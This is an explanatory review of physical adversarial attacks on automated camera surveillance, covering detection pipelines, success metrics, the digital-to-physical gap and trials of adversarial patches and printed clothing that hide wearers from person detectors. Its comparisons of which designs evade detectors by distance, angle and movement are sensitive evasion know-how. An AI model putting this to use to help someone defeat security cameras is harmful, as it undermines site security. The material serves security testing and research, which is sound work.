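# Physical adversarial attacks on camera surveillance: how systems fail in use and how to test them beforehand

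## How automated camera surveillance works and what a physical attack on it is

Automated camera surveillance uses software to find people and vehicles in video, follow them as they move and, in some installations, identify them. Shops, police forces, railways and guards at fenced sites use it because nobody can watch hundreds of screens at once. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection of one billion surveillance cameras worldwide for 2021. The software mostly consists of neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of example images.

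A printed pattern, a garment or a light in the scene can make neural networks fail on images that people interpret easily. This weakness is well documented, and its effect on security depends on which part of the surveillance system errs and how later parts handle the error.

### One person, from the lens to the guard

Suppose a man takes ten seconds to walk across a fenced yard at dusk. Light from the yard enters the camera's lens and falls on a sensor, which turns it into raw brightness readings, say 25 sets a second. A processing chip turns the readings into viewable frames, about 250 for this crossing. It sets exposure and colour, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and compresses the result. These steps run the same way whether or not anybody is in the yard, but they alter the colour and fine detail of everything in view, including the man's clothes.

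Each frame then goes to the detector, the software that draws a box around each person or object. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors usually propose many more boxes than there are objects, so a clean-up step merges those that overlap. The system also discards detections that score below a confidence threshold, which whoever sets up the system has to choose. The score is not necessarily the probability that a detection is correct, so boxes that score 0.9 may be right more or less often than nine times in ten.

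The tracker takes the surviving boxes from successive frames and links them into one path per person or object. It typically compares where each box lies, how it has been moving and what its contents look like. For the man in the yard, it outputs a single path from one fence to the other, with a label such as "person 17".

Some systems go on to identify people or vehicles. To identify a person, the software reduces a cropped image of a face or whole body to a list of numbers, compares it with stored lists, and returns a name, a ranking of candidates or no match. A variant called person re-identification matches the same body across different cameras without needing a name. A licence plate reader returns the plate's characters as text. Action recognition software, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as a surveillance task in its own right, labels what a person is doing from a sequence of video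 frames.

An alert rule then takes the paths, identities and times and either raises an alarm or does nothing. The UK Home Office's guide to its i-LIDS test footage for video analytics gives the example of a vehicle that stays parked in a defined zone for more than 60 seconds. For the yard, the rule might be to raise an alarm for any person inside the fence after six o'clock. When the rule raises an alarm, a short clip from around the suspected event goes to a human operator, who decides whether the intruder is real and whether to send somebody.

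The operator would recognise the man at once even with the pattern, but may never look at the video. Guidance from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, CPNI (2017), lists three ways to monitor live video: operators watch it, alarm triggers call attention to it, or video analytics do. If people watch the screens continuously, fooling the software does little to help an intruder. If the software chooses which pictures people see, a missed detection can also keep the operator from seeing the intruder, because there is no clip to check.

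An error in one stage can also affect later stages. A tracker cannot link a box that the detector never passed on, and face recognition cannot run on a crop that was never made. But a detector that fails in a handful of frames may do no harm if the tracker bridges the gap. For this reason, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that researchers should study the whole pipeline over time, and that results from single frames can overstate or understate an attack's effect.

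### What counts as a physical adversarial attack

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene, or to the light reaching the camera, intended to make the software err. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) classes an attack as physical if it acts before the image is recorded, either on an object in the scene or on how the camera forms the image. Digital attacks alter the pixels afterwards.

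The digital version came first and has the cleaner definition. Write *h* for the model, *x* for an image and *y* for the correct answer. An adversarial example is a changed image *x* + *σ* such that

*h*(*x* + *σ*) ≠ *y*, while ‖*σ*‖ < *η*.

Here *σ* is the change to the pixels, the bars denote its size, and *η* is a limit small enough that people do not notice the difference. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer *c*, so that *h*(*x* + *σ*) = *c*. Physical attacks have to give up the limit on size, because a change too faint for people to see is usually lost when it is printed and then captured by a camera. The attacker instead uses a visible pattern and relies on people not understanding, or not caring, what it is for.

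The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), offers a possible explanation for why a pattern can affect software that has learned what people look like. Models may pick up features that help them predict the right label in training but do not correspond to anything in human perception. If so, a texture that means nothing to a guard can still raise or lower the software's score. The effect does not depend on this explanation being correct.

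Other ways of defeating a camera resemble adversarial patterns but call for different remedies. Someone who crouches behind a wall or under a blanket removes the evidence of his presence from the image, so a human viewer can't see him either, whereas an adversarial pattern leaves that evidence in place. The distinction is not strict, since Nguyen and colleagues also classify masks, make-up and light-emitting glasses as human-designed adversarial attacks. They find that such designs usually work only against simple detection and identification software, while patterns computed with learning algorithms have misled state-of-the-art models.

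A presentation attack shows a biometric system a false or altered face, such as a photo or mask. It differs from an adversarial attack, although the two can overlap when the false face carries a computed pattern. Most recorded criminal attacks are presentation attacks. The face-recognition frauds that NIST describes involved masks, wigs, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and none required an adversarial pattern.

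A hacker who steals an administrator's password can switch off the alerts and walk in wearing ordinary clothes. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity, and it separates both hacking and physical attacks from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data or the model during training. Strong passwords, encryption and software updates protect well against hacking, but they don't stop a printed pattern, because the camera is working as designed and sending a true picture of the yard.

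In 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute changes to a model's input that would make it give a different answer. By 2016 researchers had printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. In 2019 a team at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, applied the idea to surveillance with a printed patch that hid the person carrying it from a person detector.

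### What attackers want and what they know

An attacker's obvious aim is to hide from the detector. If this works, the detector returns no box for the man in the yard, or a box with too low a score, and the rest of the system operates as if the yard were empty. With face recognition, an attacker has two options, which Wei and colleagues call dodging and impersonation. Dodging succeeds if the software fails to return the attacker's true identity. Impersonation succeeds only if the software returns the identity of one specific other person, such as somebody with permission to open the door, so it is a targeted attack in the sense above.

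An attacker may also want the system to report things that aren't there. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that distract operators by flooding the system with ghost detections, which are boxes around nonexistent objects. The design group Hyphen-Labs applied this principle to a scarf printed with about 1,200 false faces. False alarms can hide someone indirectly, because guards may start to ignore them or turn the sensitivity down.

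Finally, an attacker can disrupt the tracks while leaving the detections mostly intact. In an identity switch, the tracker mistakenly gives one person's path to another or restarts it under a new label. If "person 17" becomes "person 23" halfway across the yard, an alert for anyone crossing from one fence to the other may never trigger, even though the software detected the person throughout. A test that only counts detections would miss this failure.

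What attackers can achieve depends heavily on what they know about the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. The attacker can then calculate directly how each change to the image would change the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained parameters.

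Black-box attackers have two main options. The first is to query the target by submitting images and observing the output, which may include scores or only the final label. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is practical against an online service that accepts uploads, but much harder against a guarded yard, where each query might mean walking past the camera and waiting to see whether anyone responds. The second option is transfer, in which the attacker makes a pattern against a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target. Researchers have found that different models trained for the same task often err on the same inputs, which makes transfer possible, but a pattern generally works less well on the target than on the substitute.

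Most of the published evidence comes from white-box attacks. Of the 15 representative attacks on surveillance systems that Wei and colleagues tabulate, 13 are white-box. This is reasonable for research because, as NIST notes, white-box tests show how a system fares against the worst case. They are a poor guide to what an outsider could do without having examined the system from the inside. They are a better guide when the vendor has built on a freely downloadable detector, because an outsider can then get a good substitute for the model, and perhaps something close to the model itself.

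### Missed detections, false alarms and success rates

A missed detection occurs when the system fails to report a person or object that is present. A false alarm is a report of something that isn't there. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and an attack can exploit this trade-off.

The detector gives the man in the yard a score of 0.9 without a pattern on his jacket and 0.4 with one. At 0.4, the system discards his box and misses him if the threshold is 0.5, but keeps the box and finds him if the threshold is 0.3. The same pattern can therefore succeed or fail against the same detector depending on the threshold, which the attacker may not know and the owner can change.

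Why not set every system to 0.3, then? Suppose that the same frame contains a colleague in plain clothes, who scores 0.85, and a wheeled bin that the detector half takes for a person, at 0.35. The camera maker Bosch gives the usual formulas:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

At a threshold of 0.5, the system reports only the colleague. Its sensitivity is 1/2, because it found one of two people, and its precision is 1. At 0.3 it reports both people and the bin, so sensitivity rises to 1 and precision falls to 2/3. One false alarm is tolerable, but a site with hundreds of cameras may produce more false alarms from bins, bushes and foxes than its guards can check. Bosch notes that some products concentrate on reducing false alerts and others on catching every intruder. Products that concentrate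 on reducing false alerts are easier to evade with a pattern that lowers a person's score only slightly.

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials or frames in which the attack had its intended effect, but they differ in what they count. Some count frames. Others count videos and need a rule for when a whole video is a success. Researchers who film each person several times can count people, but they must decide whether a person still counts as a success if the detector finds them in one clip.

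These choices can change the answer completely. Suppose two hypothetical trials each have ten people in patterned jackets and one 100-frame clip per person. In trial A, the detector misses each person in 80 frames and finds them in the other 20. In trial B, it misses eight people throughout and finds the other two in every frame.

| How the study counts a success | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
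| Per frame: no detection in that frame | 80% | 80% |
| Per video: no detection in more than half the frames | 100% | 80% |
| Per video: no detection in any frame | 0% | 80% |

The two trials have very different results for the owner of the yard. Suppose the alert rule needs ten detections in a row. If the 20 frames in which each trial A intruder is detected are consecutive, all ten intruders set off the alarm. In trial B, eight of the ten do not set it off. A paper that reported only the per-frame detection rate would give the same figure for both trials.

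Official tests of surveillance products tend to score alarms. The Home Office's i-LIDS tests required systems to report defined events with minimal false alarms, and the number of individual frames the detector got wrong did not matter. Many attack papers measure errors at earlier stages, such as detection or matching, and do not always report them as success rates. One group whose work Nguyen and colleagues review reports that a detector's precision fell from 1.0 to 0.28 and restates this as a success rate of 72%. Wei and colleagues cite a fall of 60% in matching precision for an attack on person re-identification, and a success rate above 40% for an attack on trackers. Nobody can rank these three attacks by their percentages, because each percentage has a different denominator and describes a different failure.

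Even two studies that both count frames may not be comparable. One may use a detection threshold of 0.5 and the other 0.3, and in the yard example that difference alone determined whether the detector found the man. Detectors also miss some people who wear nothing unusual. Unless a study also films the same people in plain clothes and reports those misses, some of the misses it attributes to the pattern may be due to other conditions, such as the low light at dusk.

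## Why patterns that work on a screen often fail in front of a camera

Researchers usually compute an adversarial pattern and test it first by pasting it into photographs. In the yard example, they would edit the pattern onto the man's jacket in frames the camera had already recorded. The same pattern often has much less effect on the detector when somebody prints it and films it. This difference is called the digital-physical gap.

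Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the gap between screen and camera on five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They computed patches against two detectors common in research, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and pasted them into images of the objects. Then they printed the same patches as stickers and filmed them from half a metre away with a ZED2i, a two-lens camera. The detectors' mean confidence in the objects was as follows.

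| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

When printed, the patches lost about four fifths of their effect on YOLOv3 and three quarters of their effect on Faster R-CNN. The loss varied widely between objects. YOLOv3's score for the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the digital patch and to 0.58 with the printed one. Its score for the potted plant fell from 0.81 to 0.25 with the digital patch, but with the printed one it was 0.87, higher than with no patch.

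At a confidence threshold of 0.5, YOLOv3 would have missed the cup and the plant in the digital test but nothing in the printed test. Faster R-CNN would have missed nothing in either test. So some of these patches were weak even before printing, which limits what the study can show about stronger patches.

### What changes between the file and the film

Printing changes a pattern's colours because a screen mixes light, a printer mixes inks, and some screen colours have no match in ink. A pattern works through particular contrasts between colours, so a shift in those colours changes what the detector computes. Biton and colleagues compared three patches with their printed copies through three cameras and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average. This figure overstates the change because it counts even the smallest difference. When they photographed an unchanged scene twice, 30 seconds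 apart, 78% of the pixels differed.

The light in the scene then changes the printed colours again. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) used two webcams to film an indoor scene containing household objects, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They varied the brightness and hue of the light, then tried to reproduce each change by editing an image. Their main measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and correctly a detector finds the objects. A lower score means the patch works better.

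The digital patch kept its effect at every brightness, but the printed one lost it entirely when the image was overexposed, because the brightest pixels all hit the same maximum value and the contrasts between them disappeared. Dimming the light made little difference. The researchers deliberately fixed the camera's exposure time, so a camera that adjusts its own exposure would avoid some of the overexposure.

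Hue was harder to reproduce digitally. The printed patch stopped working under a range of blue and purple light, but editing the images disrupted it only slightly, and at different hues. In one comparison, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the closest digital match. A coloured lamp affects each material differently, whereas a simple edit shifts every pixel by the same rule. The researchers found the closest match using a small neural network and only 28 images, so a better match might have narrowed the gap.

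A pattern covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. Suppose the yard camera records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view and the pattern on the man's jacket is half a metre wide. The pattern spans about 120 pixels when he is 4 metres away and 12 at 40 metres. If the detector shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across before analysing it, those widths fall to 40 and 4 pixels. Each pixel averages the light that falls on it, so fine texture blends into a flat tone and only coarse shapes remain visible.

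*Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes other effects of distance. Haze shifts every colour towards the colour of the sky. The camera's optics and sensor blur the image, and the blur covers a larger share of a distant person than of a near one. Earlier researchers had mostly simulated distance by shrinking the pattern, and the shrunken copy looked less like the filmed one as the distance grew.

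In later work, printed patches still weaken with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of patch in 540 frames, under varying light and angles. The detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres.

Angle also weakens a pattern, but it contributes less to the gap between results on a screen and in front of a camera. From a camera on a pole, a pattern on a man's chest looks foreshortened, and if he leans, it also looks rotated. In tests by Schack and colleagues, the patch they placed beside the objects still worked when it was tipped or turned away from the camera by up to about 40 degrees. It failed when they rotated it by more than about 20 degrees in its own plane, like a crooked picture on a wall. Changes in angle affected the printed and digital versions similarly, probably because flat geometry is easy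 to simulate.

Folds in clothing hide some parts of a pattern, tilt others and cast shadows on the rest, and they shift with every step. *VFACamou* (2026) argues that most physical attacks carry over poorly to people because they were designed for rigid or nearly rigid objects.

Hands, bags and other people can also cover part of the pattern. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *DePatch* that older patterns are fragile because the software optimizes the whole pattern at once. This makes the parts depend on each other, so losing a small part can disable the rest. They designed a pattern, also called DePatch, whose parts would work more independently, and compared it with four older ones against YOLOv2, an older detector. Three people wore the patterns as posters fixed to the front of T-shirts, which gave 108 images per condition. The table shows the share of images in which detection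 failed for DePatch and two of the older patterns: the KU Leuven patch of 2019 and AdvTexture, a repeating design for whole garments.

| Condition | KU Leuven patch | AdvTexture | DePatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 12% | 56% | 70% |
| 3 metres | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| 4.5 metres | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| One hand over the pattern | 2% | 70% | 96% |
| Both hands over the pattern | 0% | 29% | 81% |
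| Outdoors | 25% | 36% | 57% |

The KU Leuven patch fits the explanation well, since covering it with one hand made it almost useless. The three other older patterns fit less well. They still succeeded in about 70% of images or more with one hand over them, and dropped below 30% only when both hands covered them. DePatch held up much better, but it also lost a good deal of its effect outdoors. All the patterns worked better at 3 metres than at 1.5, so moving closer does not always help an attacker.

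Results also depend on the camera's own image processing, which each manufacturer programs differently. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same scene with a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones, taking 20 pictures of each patch with each device. The KU Leuven patch hid its carrier from the detector YOLOv5 in none of the iPhone pictures and in 35% of the Canon pictures. Detection of people without a patch varied little between cameras. The researchers' own patch, computed with a simulation of in-camera processing, succeeded in 90% to 100% of the pictures from every camera.

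With 20 pictures per camera, one picture changes the rate by five percentage points, so the smaller differences between cameras may be due to chance. The difference between 0 and 7 out of 20 is less likely to be due to chance.

In-camera processing makes an attack less predictable, but not necessarily less effective. Wei, Wang and colleagues conclude that it naturally weakens attacks, but in their digital tests, four simulated processing settings raised the KU Leuven patch's success rate from 20% to between 23% and 38%. The success rate of a random-noise patch also rose, from 7% to between 9% and 15%, so the processing had probably made people slightly harder to detect in general.

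The last step, compression, discards detail that people hardly notice, which could include parts of an adversarial pattern. In the same study, JPEG compression, the usual method for photographs, reduced the new patch's success rate in the physical test only from 96% to 93%. The rates for two simplified versions rose from about 70% to about 90%. Perhaps a pattern coarse enough to survive printing and filming can also survive JPEG. Surveillance systems generally use video compression, which can discard much more detail, so a low-quality stream might give a different result.

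### Averaging over many simulated views

The standard way to make a pattern survive these changes is to simulate them while computing it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation. Instead of looking for a pattern that fools the model in one picture, the software generates many versions of the picture, some darker, some rotated, some noisier. It then looks for the pattern that works best on average. With *c* as the wrong answer that the attacker wants and *η* as the limit on visible change, as in the definition of a digital attack, the method looks for the altered image *x′* that will

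maximize E[log *P*(*c* | *t*(*x′*))]

while keeping E[*d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))] < *η*, with *t* drawn from *T*.

Here *x* is the original image or surface design, and *x′* is the altered version. *T* is the distribution of simulated viewing conditions, meaning which conditions can occur and how often, and *t* is one condition drawn from it. *t*(*x′*) is the picture the model would receive under that condition, and *P*(*c* | *t*(*x′*)) is the probability the model then gives to the answer *c*. E is the average over all draws of *t*, and *d* measures how different *x* and *x′* look. To hide a person from a detector, the attacker instead minimizes the detector's average confidence score for that person, and usually drops the limit on visible change.

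Athalye and colleagues tried the method on a 3D-printed turtle and baseball, photographing each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. In the remaining photos of both objects, it gave some other wrong answer.

This mattered because earlier printed examples had often failed when the viewpoint or lighting changed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that some researchers had concluded that physical attacks were infeasible and posed no threat. The turtle showed that they were feasible, at least for a white-box attacker and over a narrow range of camera distances.

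The method's weakness is that it averages over only the views in *T*. Athalye and colleagues say it offers no guarantees outside them. Suppose pattern A lowers the yard detector's score for the man to 0.1 when he is close but only to 0.8 when he is far away, while pattern B lowers it to 0.4 at either distance. If nine tenths of the simulated views are close ones, A averages 0.17 and B averages 0.40, so the software picks A. If nine tenths of the real camera's views are distant ones, A averages 0.73 and B still averages 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds the man in most frames, although B would have hidden him in all of them.

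Adding more variety to the simulation does not necessarily help. Cheng, Hu and colleagues tested this by filming people with printed patterns at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. They ran three trials, each with a different person in a different place, and took about 30 pictures per distance in each. A pattern computed with the usual range of simulated colour changes and noise had an average success rate of 22% against YOLOv5. Tripling that range lowered the rate to 10%, and making it ten times as large lowered it to 8%. A sheet of random coloured blocks had a success rate of 5%.

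A more accurate simulation did help. When the researchers modelled haze, blur and in-camera processing as they occur at each distance, average success rose to 65%. It reached 74% when they also dealt with a conflict between the coarse shapes that work close up and those that work far away. The wider simulation had probably failed because the pattern had to work in many views that no camera would record, which made it less effective in the views that a camera would record. Athalye and colleagues had already noted that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image.

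It is also hard to know which conditions are worth simulating. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added rain, fog, snow and other weather to the simulation and concluded that it did not help. Patterns trained with weather lowered the detector's score for the vehicles, the main measure, by less than patterns trained without it, even on images with simulated weather. But they lowered the detector's average precision slightly more, which suggests that they were stronger.

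Newer methods are designed to simulate the person as well as the camera's view. For instance, *AdvReal* (2025) trains patterns on flat images and realistic 3D models together to account for differences in viewpoint, distance and body appearance.

### Does the gap protect cameras in use?

This evidence could mean that physical conditions protect deployed systems. An intruder seldom knows a camera's processing, its exact angle or what the light will be like, and can't easily rehearse in a guarded yard. The results of Biton and colleagues support this interpretation, as do those of Schack and colleagues. So do the results for the KU Leuven patch, which succeeded in no more than 35% of pictures on any of six cameras.

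Cheng, Hu and colleagues instead attribute the gap mostly to weak early attacks, and warn that the limits of earlier patterns may give a "false impression" of robustness at medium and long distances. If they are right, the study by Biton and colleagues is weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do. It computed patches with two older methods at a software library's default settings, and the inventors of one of those methods had tested it only digitally. When Biton and colleagues used a projector and camera to compute patterns in the physical scene, they avoided the loss from printing, but this worked only under certain conditions, including a stationary object with a suitable surface.

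The six-camera test is the most direct evidence for the second reading. With the same scene, cameras and detector, the older patch succeeded in at most 35% of pictures and the newer one in at least 90%. The older patch must therefore have failed because of its own weaknesses. The full-distance pattern also kept most of its effect on two phones not used in the main trial, with average success rates of 68% and 72%.

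More recent trials support the same conclusion. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a detector found volunteers in ordinary clothes but missed them when they wore printed patches. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 74.8% in physical tests for a pattern designed for high-mounted cameras.

The evidence better supports the second reading, but only for attackers with considerable resources. The main results on different cameras and distances came from white-box attacks, and only one person carried the patches in the six-camera test. Someone who prints an old pattern from the internet faces much the same obstacles as before. The gap gives a site some protection against that person, but much less against someone who can study the detector and simulate the camera well.

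The gap also makes digital tests a poor guide to which attack an owner should prepare for. Woo and Lee compared patterns on a car's roof with patterns on the ground around it. In the digital test, the ground patterns were stronger, cutting the detector's score for the cars by 86%, against 73% for the roof patterns. The researchers then printed both and filmed parked cars in direct sun from about 40 metres up. This time the roof patterns were stronger in both pairs of results, cutting the score by 75% against 57% for the ground patterns in one pair, and by 71% against 25% in the other.

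## Hiding people from detectors: results of physical trials

Edited images are a poor guide to whether a pattern can hide someone, so the best evidence comes from trials in which people wear or carry the pattern in front of a camera. Researchers have run such trials since 2019. The strongest patterns now hide their wearers in most frames from the detector they were designed against, but they often fail against other detectors.

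### Why a detector can miss someone in plain view

In training, a detector learns which edges, shapes and textures tend to appear where people are, and it uses this evidence to score every box it considers. Suppose that a man's head and shoulders contribute 2 points and his legs 1 point, and that the detector starts from −1 because most boxes contain nobody. The total, *s*, is 2, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts to a confidence score of 0.88. If a pattern on his jacket contributes −2.5, the total falls to −0.5 and the confidence score to 0.38, even though his head, shoulders and legs still contribute 3 points. Real networks combine features in many layers, so the contributions interact rather than simply adding up.

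To hide a person, a pattern has to push the score of every box that overlaps them below the detection threshold. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé of KU Leuven attacked YOLOv2, which divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. An image 416 pixels square gives 13 × 13 cells, or 845 boxes in total. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a pattern suppresses only the best box, the detector's clean-up step keeps the next best.

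A single pattern can affect several neighbouring boxes because the detector uses much of the same evidence for each. It may also affect boxes it does not touch. Nguyen and colleagues describe a digital patch that made a YOLO detector miss objects elsewhere in the image, cutting its mean average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%.

Wu and colleagues' best pattern performed poorly when they turned it upside down. They also tried a piece of a Seurat painting that looked much like the pattern, but it was not consistently better than plain grey. The pattern must therefore exploit something specific that the detector has learned, so not every bold print will work.

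It is not clear exactly what adversarial patterns exploit in a detector. Many designers of attacks assumed that networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Huang and colleagues, who designed the AdvSerial pattern, cite newer experiments in which networks relied more on local shapes. They also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the detector's output. When people wore ordinary clothes, these parts followed the head, torso and limbs. When people wore the pattern, the parts were scattered and did not follow the body, and the detector sometimes labelled the person as something else.

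### From a carried board to printed clothes

Thys and colleagues printed their patch on a board about 40 centimetres square, which a person held in front of the body. In edited photographs, with a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%. For the printed board, they published a video and still pictures but no success rate. They noted that holding the board in the right position seemed quite important.

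Two papers presented at the same conference in 2020 reported tests of the patterns on clothing. For *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them in a printed T-shirt. The shirts hid their wearers from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%. A T-shirt printed with the KU Leuven pattern did so in 18% and 14% of frames, respectively.

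The T-shirt worked best within about 4 metres and with the wearer turned no more than 20 degrees from the camera. Its success rate fell sharply at 30 degrees, and fell to 32% when the wearer sat down, which hid part of the print. Xu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7. Later trials commonly used 0.5, which makes the detector less likely to miss a person.

Wu and colleagues photographed a person in several printed shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Including control pictures, they took 360 photos. The best shirts succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2. The researchers counted a full success only when the detector drew no box for the wearer.

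A pattern printed on the chest does little when the camera sees the wearer from the side. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, therefore covered whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses with a repeating pattern called AdvTexture. Later simulations suggest that covering more of the clothing makes a pattern much more effective. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, dressed a 3D model of a person in various designs and tested them against YOLOv5. The KU Leuven patch succeeded in 12.6% of images, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%, but the same pattern repeated over the whole outfit succeeded in 62.1%.

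### Recent trials

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited two actors for *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, aged 22 and 28 and between 178 and 188 centimetres tall. Each wore a printed shirt and trousers and turned in a circle in front of the camera, which was 4 metres away in most tests. The researchers took frames at even intervals, so side and back views counted as much as front views. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 96% of the frames.

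Wang and colleagues also made their design into clothes and filmed them from all directions, indoors and outdoors. The clothes succeeded in more than 90% of images at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The researchers tested distance in simulation, where success fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Over the same range, the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector had more trouble finding distant people whatever they wore. The design's advantage over random camouflage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

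Huang and colleagues ran the trial most like a real installation. They filmed with a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. Outdoors, the wearer was 5 to 30 metres away, so the camera looked down at about 9.5 to 45 degrees. They had designed the pattern to fool YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, and it covered most of the clothing.

The trial compared 525 images of people wearing the pattern with 525 of people in ordinary clothes. With the pattern, the detector's mean confidence fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. In 392 of the images with the pattern, confidence was below the threshold of 0.5, which gives the success rate of 74.8%. In the other 133, about one in four, the detector still found the wearer.

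Movement made a large difference. Huang and colleagues recorded ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, in which the wearer made six kinds of movement. They also tested two older designs, AdvTexture and AdvReal. For four of these movements, the table gives the share of images in which the detector found the wearer, so lower figures mean a more effective pattern.

| Movement | Ordinary clothes | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
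|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| Running | 100% | 49% | 42% | 16% |
| Swinging the arms | 100% | 61% | 52% | 29% |
| Walking | 100% | 53% | 57% | 36% |

AdvTexture worked as well as AdvSerial on standing people, so the researchers found that it was weaker only by also testing walking people. Huang and colleagues suggest that swinging arms cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's own shape. At the detection rate for walking people, the detector would find the man in the yard in about 90 of his 250 frames. That might be enough to raise an alarm, depending on how those frames are spaced and what the alert rule requires.

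Success also varied by direction and detector, which the headline figure does not show. Huang and colleagues made separate patterns for five detectors and filmed them from all around the wearer. The patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions, but their success rates fell almost to zero from a few directions behind the wearer. The YOLOv5 pattern succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front and sides, and less often from some angles behind. In the distance tests, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, which uses a different design called a transformer, remained fairly reliable at close range.

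The study covers eight detectors, but the physical results for different distances and directions cover only these five. Huang and colleagues tested the three newest, YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n, only in simulation. They do not say how many people wore the clothes, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on one person's build or way of walking.

A trial from April 2026 used much shorter distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested TriPatch, a printed patch 24 centimetres square, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. At each distance the wearer faced the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, and the researchers ran 20 tests of each combination, 180 in total. They report high success rates, especially at 1 and 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera. A camera on a pole would rarely be within 1.5 metres of anybody, though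 the paper describes that distance as far range for surveillance. The results may apply to a camera beside a door, but they are little evidence of how the patch would perform against one watching a yard.

### How much success remains on other detectors

An intruder who does not know which detector a site uses needs a pattern that also works on detectors it was not designed to fool. Early designs did this poorly. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Xu and colleagues designed T-shirts against either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, and the shirts' success rate fell to between 10% and 13% in digital tests on the other detector. The shirts designed by Wu and colleagues also transferred poorly to other detectors.

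Newer patterns transfer better between detectors, but mostly between closely related ones. In digital tests by Huang and colleagues, a pattern designed against YOLOv5 worked against YOLOv2 in 87% of images. Patterns designed against YOLO models worked in only 4% to 30% of images against Faster R-CNN and 16% to 62% against Deformable DETR. Transfer from Deformable DETR to YOLO models was more successful, at about 74% of images.

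The figures for Faster R-CNN should be treated with caution. Elsewhere in the same paper, Huang and colleagues report that a pattern designed against YOLOv2 succeeded in 79% of images against Faster R-CNN, and they do not explain why this figure is higher. If the higher figure is correct, patterns designed against one family of detectors work much better against another than their other results suggest.

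Even within the YOLO family, a pattern designed against one detector may not work against another, because the two may use different features. When people wore the pattern designed against YOLOv2, YOLOv8n still detected 64% of them and YOLOv10n detected 67%. YOLOv12n detected 92%, only slightly fewer than the 95% to 98% it detected with most of the older patterns. YOLOv12n relies more on attention mechanisms than its predecessors do, which may explain why the pattern had so little effect.

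Wang and colleagues tested transfer among ten detectors, including the recent YOLOv13 and YOLO26. Their pattern for YOLOv8 succeeded in 76% of images against YOLOv5, 63% against YOLO26 and 97% against FCOS, which is not a YOLO model. The result for FCOS may be due as much to the detector's weakness as to the pattern. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, FCOS had an average precision of only 64% for people in random textures, compared with 89% for Faster R-CNN.

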